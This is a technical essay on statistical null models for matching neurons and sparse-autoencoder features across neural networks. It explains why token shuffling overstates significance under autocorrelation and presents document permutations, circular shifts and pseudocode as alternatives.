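Neurons that match across networks may encode position. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranks the neurons of translation networks by their correlation with the best-matching neuron in other networks. In an English–Spanish model, many of the top neurons encoded a word's position in the sentence. The tendency was strongest when the ranking required a good match in every other network. Rankings based on groups of neurons more often found the identity of the current word. The networks did have position neurons in common, so these matches are not errors, but the top of the list would have misled a researcher looking for shared responses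 to content.

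## Why token shuffling makes chance matches look significant

Under a token shuffle, the match score of two features has a variance of 1/(n − 1), no matter how long either feature tends to stay active. In real text, scores between unrelated features can vary far more. If two features are each active for twenty tokens at a time, a single coincidence can give them twenty shared tokens. Shuffling scatters those tokens, so large coincidences become practically impossible. The null scores are then too close to zero, so ordinary chance matches look significant.

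### The variance for autocorrelated features

As before, let x(t) and y(t) be the standardized activations of one feature from each model, so that r = (1/n) Σₜ x(t) y(t). This time the tokens stay in order. Suppose that x and y are stationary and independent of each other. How much would r vary from one corpus of n tokens to the next?

As in the calculation for the token shuffle, the variance is 1/n² times a sum over all pairs of tokens s and t. Each term is now the average of x(s) x(t) y(s) y(t). Because x and y are independent, this equals the average of x(s) x(t) times the average of y(s) y(t). If s and t are k tokens apart, these two averages are ρx(k) and ρy(k), the autocorrelations of x and y at lag k.

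- Where s and t are the same token, both factors are 1. These n terms contribute n.
- For each lag k from 1 to n − 1 there are 2(n − k) pairs, counting both orders, and each contributes ρx(k) ρy(k).

Adding the contributions and dividing by n² gives

variance of r = (1/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum over k of (1 − k/n) ρx(k) ρy(k)]

If the autocorrelations fade long before lag n, the factor (1 − k/n) is close to 1 wherever it matters, and

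variance of r ≈ (1/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum over k of ρx(k) ρy(k)]

Under the token shuffle, the product of y's values at two different tokens averaged −1/(n − 1) whatever the distance between them, so the autocorrelation of x was multiplied by almost zero.

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces the formula to the statistician Maurice Bartlett, who derived it in 1935 for autocorrelations that decay geometrically. Work in the 1940s extended it to other kinds of decay and added the factor for finite length.

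The bracket is the ratio of the variance to its value for independent tokens. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the correlation the same chance spread. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (Haas, Goswami and von Luxburg, 2022) gives an example from weather records. Forty years of monthly data contain 480 observations. If the records from two unrelated places both have an autocorrelation of 0.9 at lag 1 that decays geometrically, the effective sample size is about 50. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, it is about 25.

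The effective sample size depends on which two features are compared, even within one corpus. It can be close to the number of tokens for two features that respond to single words, and far smaller for two that respond to a document's topic.

### Both features must be autocorrelated

The sum contains the product of the two autocorrelations. If either is zero at every lag, the sum is zero and the variance is 1/n, which is nearly the same as under the token shuffle. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, say that the ordinary test needs no correction when one of the two series is serially independent. A researcher can therefore safely compare a feature that stays on for whole paragraphs with one that fires on scattered, unpredictable tokens. This agrees with the general rule that a permutation test requires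 only the shuffled sequence to be exchangeable. If one sequence is exchangeable, the researcher can shuffle either one, because the score depends only on which rows are paired.

Prewhitening filters one sequence to remove its autocorrelation, but Cliff and colleagues found that tests on the filtered signals were still biased, in some cases more than without the filter.

The product can also be negative. If ρx(k) is 0.5^k and ρy(k) is (−0.5)^k, the bracket equals 0.6, so the true variance is smaller than the shuffled one and the test is conservative. This is unlikely to matter for sparse features, because an on-off feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens and never on two in a row has a lag-1 autocorrelation of only about −0.01.

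### How often the test fails

Suppose both features have autocorrelation 0.9^k at lag k. The product of the autocorrelations is 0.81^k, which sums to 0.81/0.19 = 4.26 over all positive lags. The true variance of r is therefore 1 + 2 × 4.26 = 9.5 times the variance under shuffling, and its standard deviation is √9.5 = 3.1 times as large. A one-sided test at the nominal 5 percent level rejects when r exceeds 1.645 shuffled standard deviations. That threshold equals 0.53 true standard deviations, so an unrelated pair exceeds it about 30 percent of the time.

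Stricter thresholds make the discrepancy worse. With 98,304 candidates, a Bonferroni correction at the 5 percent level requires a score of about 4.9 shuffled standard deviations. This should keep the chance of even one unrelated candidate passing to at most 5 percent, but if every pair had the autocorrelations above, about 5,600 would pass.

Adding text does not lower the 30 percent rejection rate, because the true and the shuffled standard deviations both shrink in proportion to 1/√n and their ratio stays at 3.1.

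If a rare on-off feature has the same chance of switching off at every active token, an autocorrelation of 0.9^k corresponds to episodes averaging ten tokens, and episodes averaging L tokens give (1 − 1/L)^k. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured a mean of 1.8 tokens in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B. Two features with that mean would give a bracket of only about 1.5, while two features with episodes averaging 25 tokens would give about 25.

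Dependence within documents has a similar effect even when the order of the tokens is irrelevant. Suppose a corpus consists of independent documents of 1,024 tokens, and each feature's activations at any two tokens of the same document have a correlation of 0.1, regardless of distance. The products x(t) y(t) then have a within-document correlation of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each token has 1,023 others in its document, so the variance grows by a factor of

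1 + 1,023 × 0.01 = 11.2

A nominal 5 percent test rejects about 31 percent of unrelated pairs.

Economists know this factor from surveys in which people from the same region resemble each other. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives an example with 18,946 workers in 49 groups defined by US state. Within a state, the unexplained parts of the workers' earnings had a correlation of only 0.032, but the explanatory variables had a correlation of 1 because they were the same for everyone. As a result, the correct standard errors were 3.7 times as large as the usual ones.

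A within-document correlation of 0.1 is also modest. A feature that fires on 10% of the tokens in 10% of the documents, and nowhere else, has a correlation of about 0.09.

Long documents add less information than their length suggests. In the example, each document of 1,024 tokens is worth about 91 independent tokens, and no document, however long, can be worth more than 1/0.01 = 100. Uneven lengths reduce the information further. Cameron and Miller's correction for them adds the variance of the lengths divided by their mean. If half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 1,948, the mean is still 1,024, but the factor rises from 11.2 to 19.6.

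| Autocorrelation of both features | Variance relative to the token shuffle | Unrelated pairs that pass a nominal 5 percent one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| None in at least one feature | 1 | 5 percent |
| Episodes averaging 1.8 tokens | 1.5 | 9 percent |
| Episodes averaging 10 tokens (0.9^k) | 9.5 | 30 percent |
| 0.1 within documents of 1,024 tokens | 11.2 | 31 percent |
| Episodes averaging 25 tokens | 25 | 37 percent |

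The rates in the table assume that the scores are roughly normal, which is reasonable for features that fire in many separate places.

The within-document shuffle solves the problem in the fourth row because it preserves the document averages, which account for all the dependence in that example. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes the same effect in regression, where giving each cluster its own average removes the correlation caused by a shared cluster effect. But the within-document shuffle does not help with the episodes in the other rows.

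The lag-1 autocorrelation isn't enough to tell how serious the problem is. Two features with autocorrelations of 0.5^k at lag k have a bracket of 1.7. If the autocorrelations also start at 0.5 but decay as k^(−0.32), the rate Luo and colleagues fitted to the persistence of feature projections, the bracket is about 12 in documents of 1,024 tokens. Most of the excess comes from lags at which each autocorrelation looks negligible.

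### Persistent features at the top of the list

Haas and colleagues tested shuffling on simulated pairs of independent series, each 100 time steps long. They compared the true 95th percentile of the correlation with the estimate from shuffling. The two agreed when autocorrelation was low, but as autocorrelation increased, the true percentile rose while the shuffled estimate stayed the same.

The shuffle also doesn't correct the ranking of matches. It gives every pair the same null mean and standard deviation, so ranking pairs by z-score gives the same order as ranking them by raw correlation. Among unrelated pairs, the more persistent ones have more widely scattered correlations, so they fill the top of the list.

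In another simulation, Haas and colleagues gave half the places on a map a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.7 and the other half 0.2. They then linked the places whose records correlated most. The places with higher autocorrelation received more links, even though the true correlations depended almost entirely on distance. Real monthly temperatures showed a similar pattern, with the number of links rising steeply at places with an autocorrelation above 0.7. The true correlations in the real data are unknown, but Haas and colleagues suspect that many of those links are spurious. A list of weak feature matches would have the same bias towards features that stay on for long stretches.

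Instead of shuffling, one can use the variance formula directly. Cliff and colleagues replace n with the effective sample size in the usual t-test for a correlation. This requires estimating the autocorrelations from the data, and Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, warn that the estimation errors accumulate in the sum. The estimated variance can be negative, in which case *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* replaces it with 1/n, the value for independent samples. Medrano and colleagues avoid the sum by estimating the effective sample size from how fast the signals change, but their method assumes smooth signals, and SAE features jump between zero and large values.

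A better estimate of the variance would still not be enough for the rarest features.

### Rare features and single episodes

A rare feature may fire in only a few episodes in the whole corpus. It then overlaps by chance with other rare features less often than it would if the tokens were shuffled, but the overlaps are much larger.

Suppose a corpus has 5 million tokens, and a feature of model A is active in one run of 50 tokens. Model B has 100,000 candidate features, each also active in a single run of 50 tokens. The runs are placed independently at random, and each feature is either on or off at each token.

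For such features the match score is almost exactly the number of shared tokens divided by 50, so sharing 25 tokens gives a correlation of 0.5. A candidate shares at least 25 tokens if its run starts no more than 25 tokens before or after A's run. That is 51 of about 5 million starting places, a probability of about 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 candidates, we expect 100,000 × 51 / 5,000,000 = 1.02 to reach 0.5, and the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent.

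After a token shuffle, B's 50 active tokens are scattered across the corpus. The hypergeometric formula then gives a probability of about 10^(−114) that a candidate shares 25 or more tokens with A's feature. Multiplying by 100,000 candidates raises this only to about 10^(−109).

Shuffling doesn't change the expected overlap, which is 50 × 50 / 5,000,000 = 0.0005 tokens per candidate, or 50 tokens over all candidates. With the runs intact, about two candidates overlap A's feature, and they share 25 tokens each with it on average. After shuffling, about 50 candidates share one token each with it.

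Repeating the whole best-match search after every shuffle does not fix this. The best null score is nearly always 0.02 (one shared token out of 50), and in about 1 percent of shuffles it is 0.04. A best match of 0.5 would therefore get the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allows, even though about 64 percent of features of this kind would have a correlation of 0.5 or more with an unrelated feature by chance.

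Using the effective sample size does not help much either. The autocorrelation of a single run of 50 tokens falls linearly from 1 at lag 0 to 0 at lag 50, so the bracketed term is 33 and the effective sample size is about 150,000. The standard deviation of r is then 0.0026, which is correct, but it puts a correlation of 0.5 more than 190 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution would also give that a probability of practically zero. The variance averages over many candidates with no overlap and a few with a large overlap, so it is a poor guide to the size of the largest overlap. For features like these, the number of separate episodes in which both fire is better evidence than the number of tokens they share.

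The example is an idealisation, and it is extreme in several ways.

- Features usually fire in more than one place. If every feature had ten runs of 50 tokens, an unrelated candidate would need about five aligned runs to reach 0.5, which practically never happens. One aligned run gives 0.1, and the best of 100,000 candidates would typically score about that. After a token shuffle, the best score would be about 0.006.
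- Runs of 50 tokens are long. For runs of L tokens, the expected number of candidates that overlap by half or more is about (number of candidates) × (L + 1) / (number of tokens). Runs of four tokens would give 0.1 in place of 1.02.
- Real activations vary in strength. If one episode is much stronger than the rest, it can dominate the correlation, and a feature with many episodes then behaves almost like a feature with one.
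- Real episodes do not fall at random places. Rare features may be concentrated in the same unusual documents, such as lists or computer code, which makes coincidences more common than in the example.

Chance matches can also outscore the token-shuffle null when features fire on scattered tokens rather than an unbroken run. Suppose each feature fires on 50 scattered tokens in one randomly chosen 1,024-token document. The corpus has about 4,900 documents, so about 20 of the 100,000 candidates fall in the same document as A's feature. The best of them typically shares five or six tokens with it, for a correlation of about 0.1. That is well below 0.5 but five times the best score after a token shuffle.

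### The same error in genome research

Geneticists face a closely related problem when they mark stretches of a genome that share some property and test whether two sets of stretches overlap more than expected by chance. *Efficient Analysis of Annotation Colocalization Accounting for Genomic Contexts* objects to null models that scatter single positions at random, because they preserve neither the stretches nor their lengths. Moving whole stretches is more faithful to the data but makes exact p-values very hard to compute.

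In *The Genomic HyperBrowser*, Sandve, Gundersen and colleagues (2010) used different null models to test whether a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA overlaps with a type of short, repeated DNA sequence in 19 windows of a mouse chromosome. When they randomized the marked positions and kept only their total number, as a token shuffle does, 10 of the 19 windows were significant. Only one window was significant when they moved the marked stretches whole, and none were when they also kept the lengths of the gaps between stretches.

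Randomizing the repeated sequences instead gave 10, 5 and 4 significant windows, so the count also depended on which side was randomized. The true number is unknown, and the stricter null models may have missed real relations.

*Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2014) settled that question for simulated data in which points and stretches were generated independently. When the points were clustered, scattering them uniformly produced 19 false rejections in 100 tests, even after a correction for multiple testing. Preserving the distances between neighbouring points produced none. Clustering the stretches but not the points also produced no false rejections. This follows from the variance formula, because unclustered points have no autocorrelation, so the product is zero.

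Ferkingstad and colleagues then paired the real binding sites of a protein with simulated stretches, which could not be related to them. Uniform scattering gave false rejections in 4 of the 14 windows with the most data, and keeping the distances gave none. They conclude that null models which preserve more of the data usually give larger p-values, as long as the correlations within the data are positive.

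### When the choice of null matters

For frequent features on millions of tokens, the error is often harmless. On 5 million tokens, the shuffled standard deviation is 0.00045, and the best of 100,000 unrelated candidates would score about 0.002. Multiplying the variance by 11.2 raises that best score to about 0.007. A match score of 0.5 is far above both. It would be an ordinary best match among such features only if autocorrelation made the 5 million tokens equivalent to fewer than a hundred independent ones.

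Chance matches score higher on smaller corpora. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) matches features across models on 13,383 time points from episodes of a television series, and avoids shuffling because the sequences are autocorrelated. If the time points were independent, the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates would have a correlation of about 0.03 with the target feature. If the target and the candidates each had an autocorrelation of 0.9^k at lag k, the best correlation would be about 0.09.

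Rare features are more likely to produce high correlations by chance in a small corpus. If every feature fired in one run of ten tokens, about eight of 16,384 candidates would reach a correlation of 0.5 by chance in a corpus of 22,500 tokens, the size Lan and colleagues used for the Gemma models. Anyone relying on those activation correlations themselves would need a stricter null than a token shuffle.

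Whether a weak correlation is significant also depends on the width of the null. Ognev and colleagues report a median best match of 0.44 between features of separately trained SAEs in different models. When they matched raw activation dimensions instead, over 300,000 tokens, the median was 0.14. With 2,000 candidates, the best absolute correlation between unrelated dimensions would be about 0.007 if tokens were independent, and 0.02 if the null's variance were 11.2 times as large. For chance to typically produce 0.14, the variance would have to be about 450 times the variance under shuffling. In documents of 1,024 tokens, that would require a within-document correlation of about 0.67 in both dimensions. That correlation is high, but a researcher can measure whether it occurs.

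Ognev and colleagues also pair features at random, matching them for how often they fire, and report a chance correlation of about zero. This baseline suits their shared features, which have a fixed partner in every model. It would not be enough for a best match, which depends on the spread of chance correlations as well as their average. Autocorrelation leaves the average at zero but changes the spread, so the search behind each null score has to run on sequences whose episodes are still intact.

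## Permuting whole documents between two models

The token shuffle is too lenient because it breaks up activation sequences. A document permutation keeps each sequence intact and changes only which documents are paired across the two models. The researcher draws a random permutation π of the document indices and compares model A's activations on document i with model B's on document π(i), token by token from the start of each.

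Suppose first that there are D documents of L tokens each, so that n = DL. If x(i, t) and y(i, t) are the standardized activations of one feature from each model at token t of document i, the null score is

r = (1/n) × the sum over i and t of x(i, t) y(π(i), t)

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar operation as a control. It compares the neighbourhoods of sentences with those of their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 activations, and the similarity drops to about zero when the sentences are mismatched. This shows where the null distribution is centred, but testing a best match also requires the distribution's spread, which takes many permutations to estimate.

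### Why the test is exact

Suppose the documents are independent draws from one source, and A's activations on a document are independent of B's activations on the same document. If we hold A's activations fixed, B's D blocks of activations are independent draws from one distribution, so the observed assignment of blocks to A's documents is equally likely to be any of the D! possible assignments.

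This argument holds whatever happens inside a block. The test keeps its stated error rate even if the activations are autocorrelated, drift with position or consist of one long firing episode. In the example of the five unrelated texts, each block was a single number.

Statisticians who analyse brain images call this method whole-block exchange. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, require blocks of equal size with observations in a consistent order, which they keep fixed when they permute the blocks.

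With more than a few documents, there are too many assignments (D!) to try them all. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the p-value with the added 1 remains valid if the researcher draws permutations uniformly from a group, and the permutations of whole documents form one. On average, a random permutation leaves one document in place, however many documents there are, and that document still pairs the two models correctly. Discarding every draw that leaves a document in place would lose the guarantee, because the remaining permutations don't form a group. Two permutations that each move every document can combine into one that leaves some in place. Keeping the discarded draws would change the score little, since one document in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of it.

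### What the null distribution preserves

The variance of r is again 1/n² times a sum over pairs of tokens. A document permutation matches two tokens k apart in one of A's documents with two tokens k apart in one of B's, so the product of the partners averages ρy(k), the autocorrelation of B's feature, whereas under the token shuffle it averaged almost zero because the partners came from unrelated places. Pairs of tokens that span two documents contribute almost nothing. For stationary features, this gives the earlier variance formula for unrelated autocorrelated features, except that the lags stop at L − 1 and the factor (1 − k/n) becomes (1 − k/L). This is the true variance for such features when the documents are independent. For a correlation of 0.1 within documents of 1,024 tokens, the permutations reproduce the factor of 11.2 calculated earlier, without an estimate of the autocorrelation.

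The mean of r can differ from zero as well. Averaged over all permutations, it is

mean of r = (1/L) × the sum over t of (average of x at token t) × (average of y at token t)

where the averages run over documents. This is the part of the correlation that comes from position alone. Two features that share nothing but an extreme value of 50 on the first token of every 1,000-token document had a correlation of 0.71, and here the null is centred on 0.71 too. This works only if token t has the same position in the model's input for every document. A researcher who lines up documents at different offsets loses it.

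The null also works for rare features. In the earlier example, A's feature and each of 100,000 candidates fired in a single run of 50 tokens. Suppose the 5 million tokens form 5,000 documents. Each permutation pairs the one document where A's feature fires with a random document of B. About 20 candidates fire in that document, and each has about a 5 percent chance of overlapping A's run by half or more. About 64 percent of permutations therefore give a best match of 0.5 or higher. Unrelated features of this kind reach 0.5 equally often in the original order.

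### Critical values and calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues turn permutations of this kind into a general procedure for comparing models. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of representations have no relationship beyond the statistics of each set on its own, and they assume that the rows are exchangeable if it is true. They draw K permutations and sort the K null scores together with the observed score. The critical value is

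τ = the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest

where α is the significance level and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of 201 scores. An observed score above τ must be among the ten largest, so its p-value is at most 10/201, just under 0.05.

They then rescale the observed score so that 0 means "no better than chance":

calibrated score = max[(observed score − τ) / (highest possible score − τ), 0]

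A perfect score remains 1, and any score at or below τ becomes 0. For a match score of 0.3, the calibrated score is 0.29 if τ is 0.01, but 0.125 if τ is 0.2. The calibrated score depends on the chosen α, so Gröger and colleagues report the p-value beside it. They also tried z-scores, which gave misleading results when the null distribution was skewed, as it is for sparse features that overlap in only a few places.

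### Repeating the search under every permutation

Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of A with every layer of B and report the highest score. That maximum grows with the number of comparisons even when the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove a bound for null scores whose upper tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected maximum of M such scores exceeds their mean by at most

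σ × [√(2 ln M) + 1/√(2 ln M)]

For M = 98,304 this is 5.0σ. Rare features have heavier tails, so the formula is no substitute for repeating the search.

As described earlier, Gröger and colleagues apply each permutation to all layers of B and recompute the maximum:

T(k) = the maximum over layers l of A and m of B of s(X_l, π_k(Y_m))

Here s is the similarity score, X_l and Y_m are the activations at the two layers, and π_k is the k-th permutation. The maxima T(1), …, T(K) replace the null scores in the formulas for τ and p. You and colleagues explain that a common permutation keeps the samples aligned across the layers of each model and breaks only the alignment between the models.

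For features, one document permutation likewise moves the whole of model B, and the researcher searches all of B's features again for the best match to A's feature i:

best null score for i = the maximum over j of r(i, j), computed after the permutation

This corrects for the search through B, but testing every feature of A raises a second multiple-testing problem. A Bonferroni correction would require nearly two million permutations. Winkler and colleagues need far fewer because they record the largest statistic anywhere in the brain image under each permutation and compare every observed statistic with those maxima. The equivalent for features is to record the largest best-match score across all of A's features under each permutation. With 999 permutations, the corrected p-value can be as low as 0.001.

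The drawback is that the features with the widest null distributions determine the threshold for all features. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a statistic with the same null distribution at every point of the image. Raw match scores lack this property because the scores of persistent and rare features vary more by chance. Leaving out features that fire in very few documents helps, and it does not bias the test if the selection for each model uses only that model's activations.

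An alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. Gröger and colleagues use it across pairs of models. It also needs small p-values, and with 500 permutations no p-value can be below 0.002. At the 5 percent level, nothing passes unless about 4 percent of all the features tested reach that minimum.

### Results for vision and language models

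Gröger and colleagues tested an earlier finding that representations become more alike as models become more capable. They applied their procedure to 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model.

One of their scores was linear CKA, a global similarity measure. It adds up the squared covariances between every feature of A and every feature of B, then divides by a normalizing factor. A squared covariance is never negative, so chance covariances accumulate instead of cancelling. If all features are independent with variance 1, the expected sum is the number of A's features times the number of B's, divided by n − 1. Wider models therefore score higher by chance. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

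Another score was nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each sample's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance value is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the models' width. The correlation with capability barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

All 204 pairs exceeded the null on both kinds of measure, most of them with the smallest p-value that 500 permutations allow. Calibration weakened a trend across models, but it did not make any pair look unrelated. The p-values alone would not have shown that the trend weakened.

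Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge in their local neighbourhoods but not in their global structure. In September 2026 You and colleagues challenged that conclusion, using the same calibration, the same number of image–text pairs and again 204 model pairs. For each model, they linked the samples in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every sample, and then counted the links that two models shared. All 204 model pairs were significant on this global measure, which ranked them almost as nearest-neighbour overlap did (rank correlation 0.968).

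Agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. At a moderate level of strictness, both measures fell to less than 6 percent of their original calibrated values. Results from 143 combinations of video and language models followed the same pattern. Researchers can use the permutations to measure how high a score gets by chance, but the choice of score determines what kind of similarity the test can detect.

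Both studies average each text into one row, so freely permuting the rows permutes whole documents. In a token-level matrix, the same free permutation would shuffle tokens. For grouped samples, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations, which either move rows within their groups or move whole groups.

### Documents of unequal length

If document i has 1,948 tokens and document π(i) has 100, most tokens in the longer document have no partner. Truncating each pair to the shorter document's length would make the null scores incomparable with the observed score, because they would come from less text and from a mix of tokens that changes with each permutation. In a corpus where half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 1,948, a random pairing would keep only about 55 percent of the tokens.

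Concatenating model B's documents in a new order keeps every token, but the document boundaries no longer match model A's, so their positions are misaligned.

It is safer to make the documents the same length before permuting them. The researcher can use the first 512 tokens of every document and omit any shorter ones, or group the documents by length, cut each to the length of the shortest in its group and permute within groups. The observed score must be computed on the same shortened documents. If the models use different tokenizers, length should be measured in aligned rows.

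### Several contexts from one document

Models read long documents in pieces called contexts. Contexts from one article share a subject and often an author, so they are not independent. Suppose each article has 5,120 tokens in five contexts, and each feature's activations correlate at 0.1 between any two tokens of the same article. The true variance is then 52 times what it would be with independent tokens, but permuting contexts separately gives only 11.2 times. A nominal 5 percent test would therefore reject the null hypothesis for about 22 percent of unrelated pairs.

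The simplest remedy is to keep one context per document. To use every context, the researcher moves all of a document's contexts together, in order, and swaps only documents with the same number of contexts. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends this to blocks nested inside blocks. Two branches of the hierarchy can be swapped only if they have the same size and the same internal dependence.

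In their simulations, free shuffling kept the correct error rate when either of the two variables was independent across observations, and failed when both were dependent. This agrees with the variance formula, which multiplies the two autocorrelations. Restricted permutations kept the correct rate for normally distributed data at every level of dependence, but lost a little power when the data were independent.

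They also analysed brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, whose participants include many twins and siblings. With free shuffling, they found four small regions where the thickness or area of the cortex seemed related to height, weight or body mass index. None remained significant when the permutations preserved the family structure.

Packing several documents into one context can also make the activations on one document depend on the document before it. Running the documents separately prevents this. Otherwise, the test has to permute whole packed contexts.

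### Near-duplicate texts

Copies of one text are not independent evidence either. Suppose two unrelated features happen to fire on the same sentence of a software licence, and the corpus of 5,000 documents contains ten copies of that licence. In the original order, the features fire together on all ten copies, while a random permutation almost never pairs one copy with another. The p-value is then tiny, although the evidence is a single coincidence. Removing duplicates beforehand solves this. A researcher can also treat a cluster of copies as one block, but then needs other blocks of the same size and structure to exchange it with.

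### Mixed languages and kinds of text

Document permutation tests whether A's and B's activations on a document are independent, and they are not if both features simply prefer the same language. In the earlier corpus of 100 documents, ten of them French, two features fired on separately chosen halves of the French tokens and had a correlation of 0.47. Permuting documents over the whole corpus gives a null centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.003 for the token shuffle. A permuted correlation reaches 0.47 only if all ten of B's French documents are paired with French documents of A, which happens in about 1 in 17 trillion permutations.

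To test any claim more specific than a shared response to French, the researcher should permute French documents only among themselves, and permute code separately from prose. The null is then centred on 0.47, as it was under the within-document shuffle. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes permuting within categories as a well-known remedy for a categorical confounder, meaning a variable, such as language, that influences both features being compared. These restricted permutations form a subgroup of all permutations, and *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) includes such subgroups among the cases that give valid p-values.

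Subject matter is harder to control because it has no fixed categories. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) reviews a theorem that applies when the confounder varies continuously. Under this theorem, a test that controls its error rate for every continuous distribution satisfying the null hypothesis has no more power than random guessing. A useful test therefore needs a further assumption, and the paper assumes that the activations' distributions change smoothly with the confounder. The researcher can then sort similar documents into bins and permute within each bin.

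Finer bins control the confounder more closely, but each contains fewer documents, which may reduce the test's power. Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, even bins of two lose at most a constant amount of power compared with the best possible test. So a researcher could pair each document with another on a similar subject and decide at random whether to swap them. The bins must come from the confounder, for instance from labels or a separate topic model, not from the activations being compared.

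### Too few documents

There are at most D! whole-block permutations, which is 120 for five documents. For sparse features, the test is limited more by the number of documents in which the feature fires. If A's feature fires in only one of D documents, then 1 in D permutations leaves that document in place and reproduces the observed score exactly, so the p-value cannot fall much below 1/D, however many permutations the researcher draws. If the feature fires in two documents, the limit is 1/[D(D − 1)].

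*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a comparison based on 200 samples of at most 200 tokens each. With 200 samples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005 for a feature that fires in one sample and 0.000025 for a feature that fires in two. A Bonferroni correction for 98,304 features requires a p-value of about 0.0000005, so only features that fire in at least three samples could pass. Cutting the same texts into more pieces would not help, because pieces of the same text are not independent.

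A single long text, such as a novel, has no separate documents to permute. For time-ordered recordings, Waehner and colleagues adapt Gröger and colleagues' procedure by replacing permutations with circular shifts. They report the excess over the null instead of the calibrated score.

### Pseudocode for token-level activations

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 permutations. In their tests, the critical value was stable from about 50 permutations, and the calibrated scores settled between 100 and 200.

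Each permutation requires repeating the full search. For 98,304 neurons in each model and 5 million tokens, one search takes about 5 × 10^16 multiplications, so a researcher may have to test a random sample of A's neurons. SAE features take far less computation. If each SAE has 128 active features per token, only 128 × 128 products per token are nonzero, or about 8 × 10^10 in total. To skip the zero products, the code should sum the raw products first and correct for the means and standard deviations afterwards.

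```
INPUT
  A(d, t, i)   activation of feature i of model A at token t of document d
  B(d, t, j)   activation of feature j of model B at the same token
  class(d)     same class = same kind of text, length and context structure
  K, alpha     number of permutations, significance level

PREPARE
  remove near-duplicate documents
  store all contexts of one document together, in order, as one d
  drop features that fire in too few documents
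  standardize each feature over all documents and tokens

FUNCTION best_matches(order)
  for each feature i of A:
      for each feature j of B:
          r(j) = mean over d and t of A(d, t, i) * B(order(d), t, j)
      best(i) = largest r(j)
  return best

observed = best_matches(original order)

for k = 1 to K:
    order = random permutation of the documents within each class
    null(k) = best_matches(order)      # one order for all features of B
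    top(k) = largest value in null(k)  # over all features of A

for each feature i of A:
    p(i) = (1 + number of k with null(k, i) >= observed(i)) / (K + 1)
    p_corrected(i) = (1 + number of k with top(k) >= observed(i)) / (K + 1)
    pool = observed(i) and all K values null(k, i), smallest first
    tau = value at rank ceiling((1 - alpha) * (K + 1)) in pool
    if tau < 1:
        calibrated(i) = max((observed(i) - tau) / (1 - tau), 0)
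    else:
        calibrated(i) = 0
```

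## Circular shifts of activation sequences

A circular shift needs only one long sequence, such as a model's activations on a novel, whereas a document permutation needs many separate documents. The researcher moves all of model B's activations along the text by the same number of tokens, and those that pass the end wrap around to the start. Firing episodes stay intact but now line up with model A's activations on different tokens.

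### The algorithm

For each null score, the researcher draws a shift d at random from 0 to n − 1, where n is the number of tokens, and pairs A's activations at token t with B's at token t − d. Positions before the start wrap around to the end, written "mod n" below.

The search and the p-value are the same as for document permutations. In the pseudocode, a random shift takes the place of the random order of documents:

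```
d = random whole number from 0 to n - 1      # one shift for all features of B
r(j) = correlation over t of A(t, i) and B((t - d) mod n, j)
```

A sequence of n activations has only n different circular shifts, counting the original order, so testing all of them can't give a p-value below 1/n. This limit is severe for five texts but not for five million tokens. In the earlier example of five unrelated texts, B's numbers 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 have five rotations, whose correlations with A's numbers are 0.8, 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 and 0.3. The observed order has the highest correlation, so p is 1/5, whereas the full set of 120 orders gave 0.067.

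A circular shift changes only how model B's activations align with model A's. Like a shared token shuffle, it keeps each feature's values and the co-firing within model B, but it also keeps the order of the tokens if we treat the text as a circle. The circular autocorrelation Ry(k) of a feature in B, which is its correlation with a copy of itself rotated by k tokens, is therefore exactly the same before and after the shift.

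Over all n shifts, each activation of A meets each activation of B once, so the mean of r is exactly zero. The variance follows from the same sum over pairs of tokens as before:

variance of r = (1/n) × the sum over k from 0 to n − 1 of Rx(k) Ry(k)

The term for k = 0 is 1, and lags k and n − k contribute equally. The formula is the same as the earlier one for unrelated autocorrelated features, except that it uses the circular autocorrelations of the data instead of the true autocorrelations.

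As with document permutations, the null works for rare features. In the earlier example of features with a single run of 50 tokens, about 64 percent of shifts give a best match of 0.5 or higher.

### Circular stationarity and the break at the wrap

A sequence is circularly stationary if all its rotations have the same joint distribution. The n circular shifts form a group, since undoing a shift or combining two gives another shift. The test is therefore exact if B's sequence is circularly stationary and independent of A's, whatever the structure of A's sequence.

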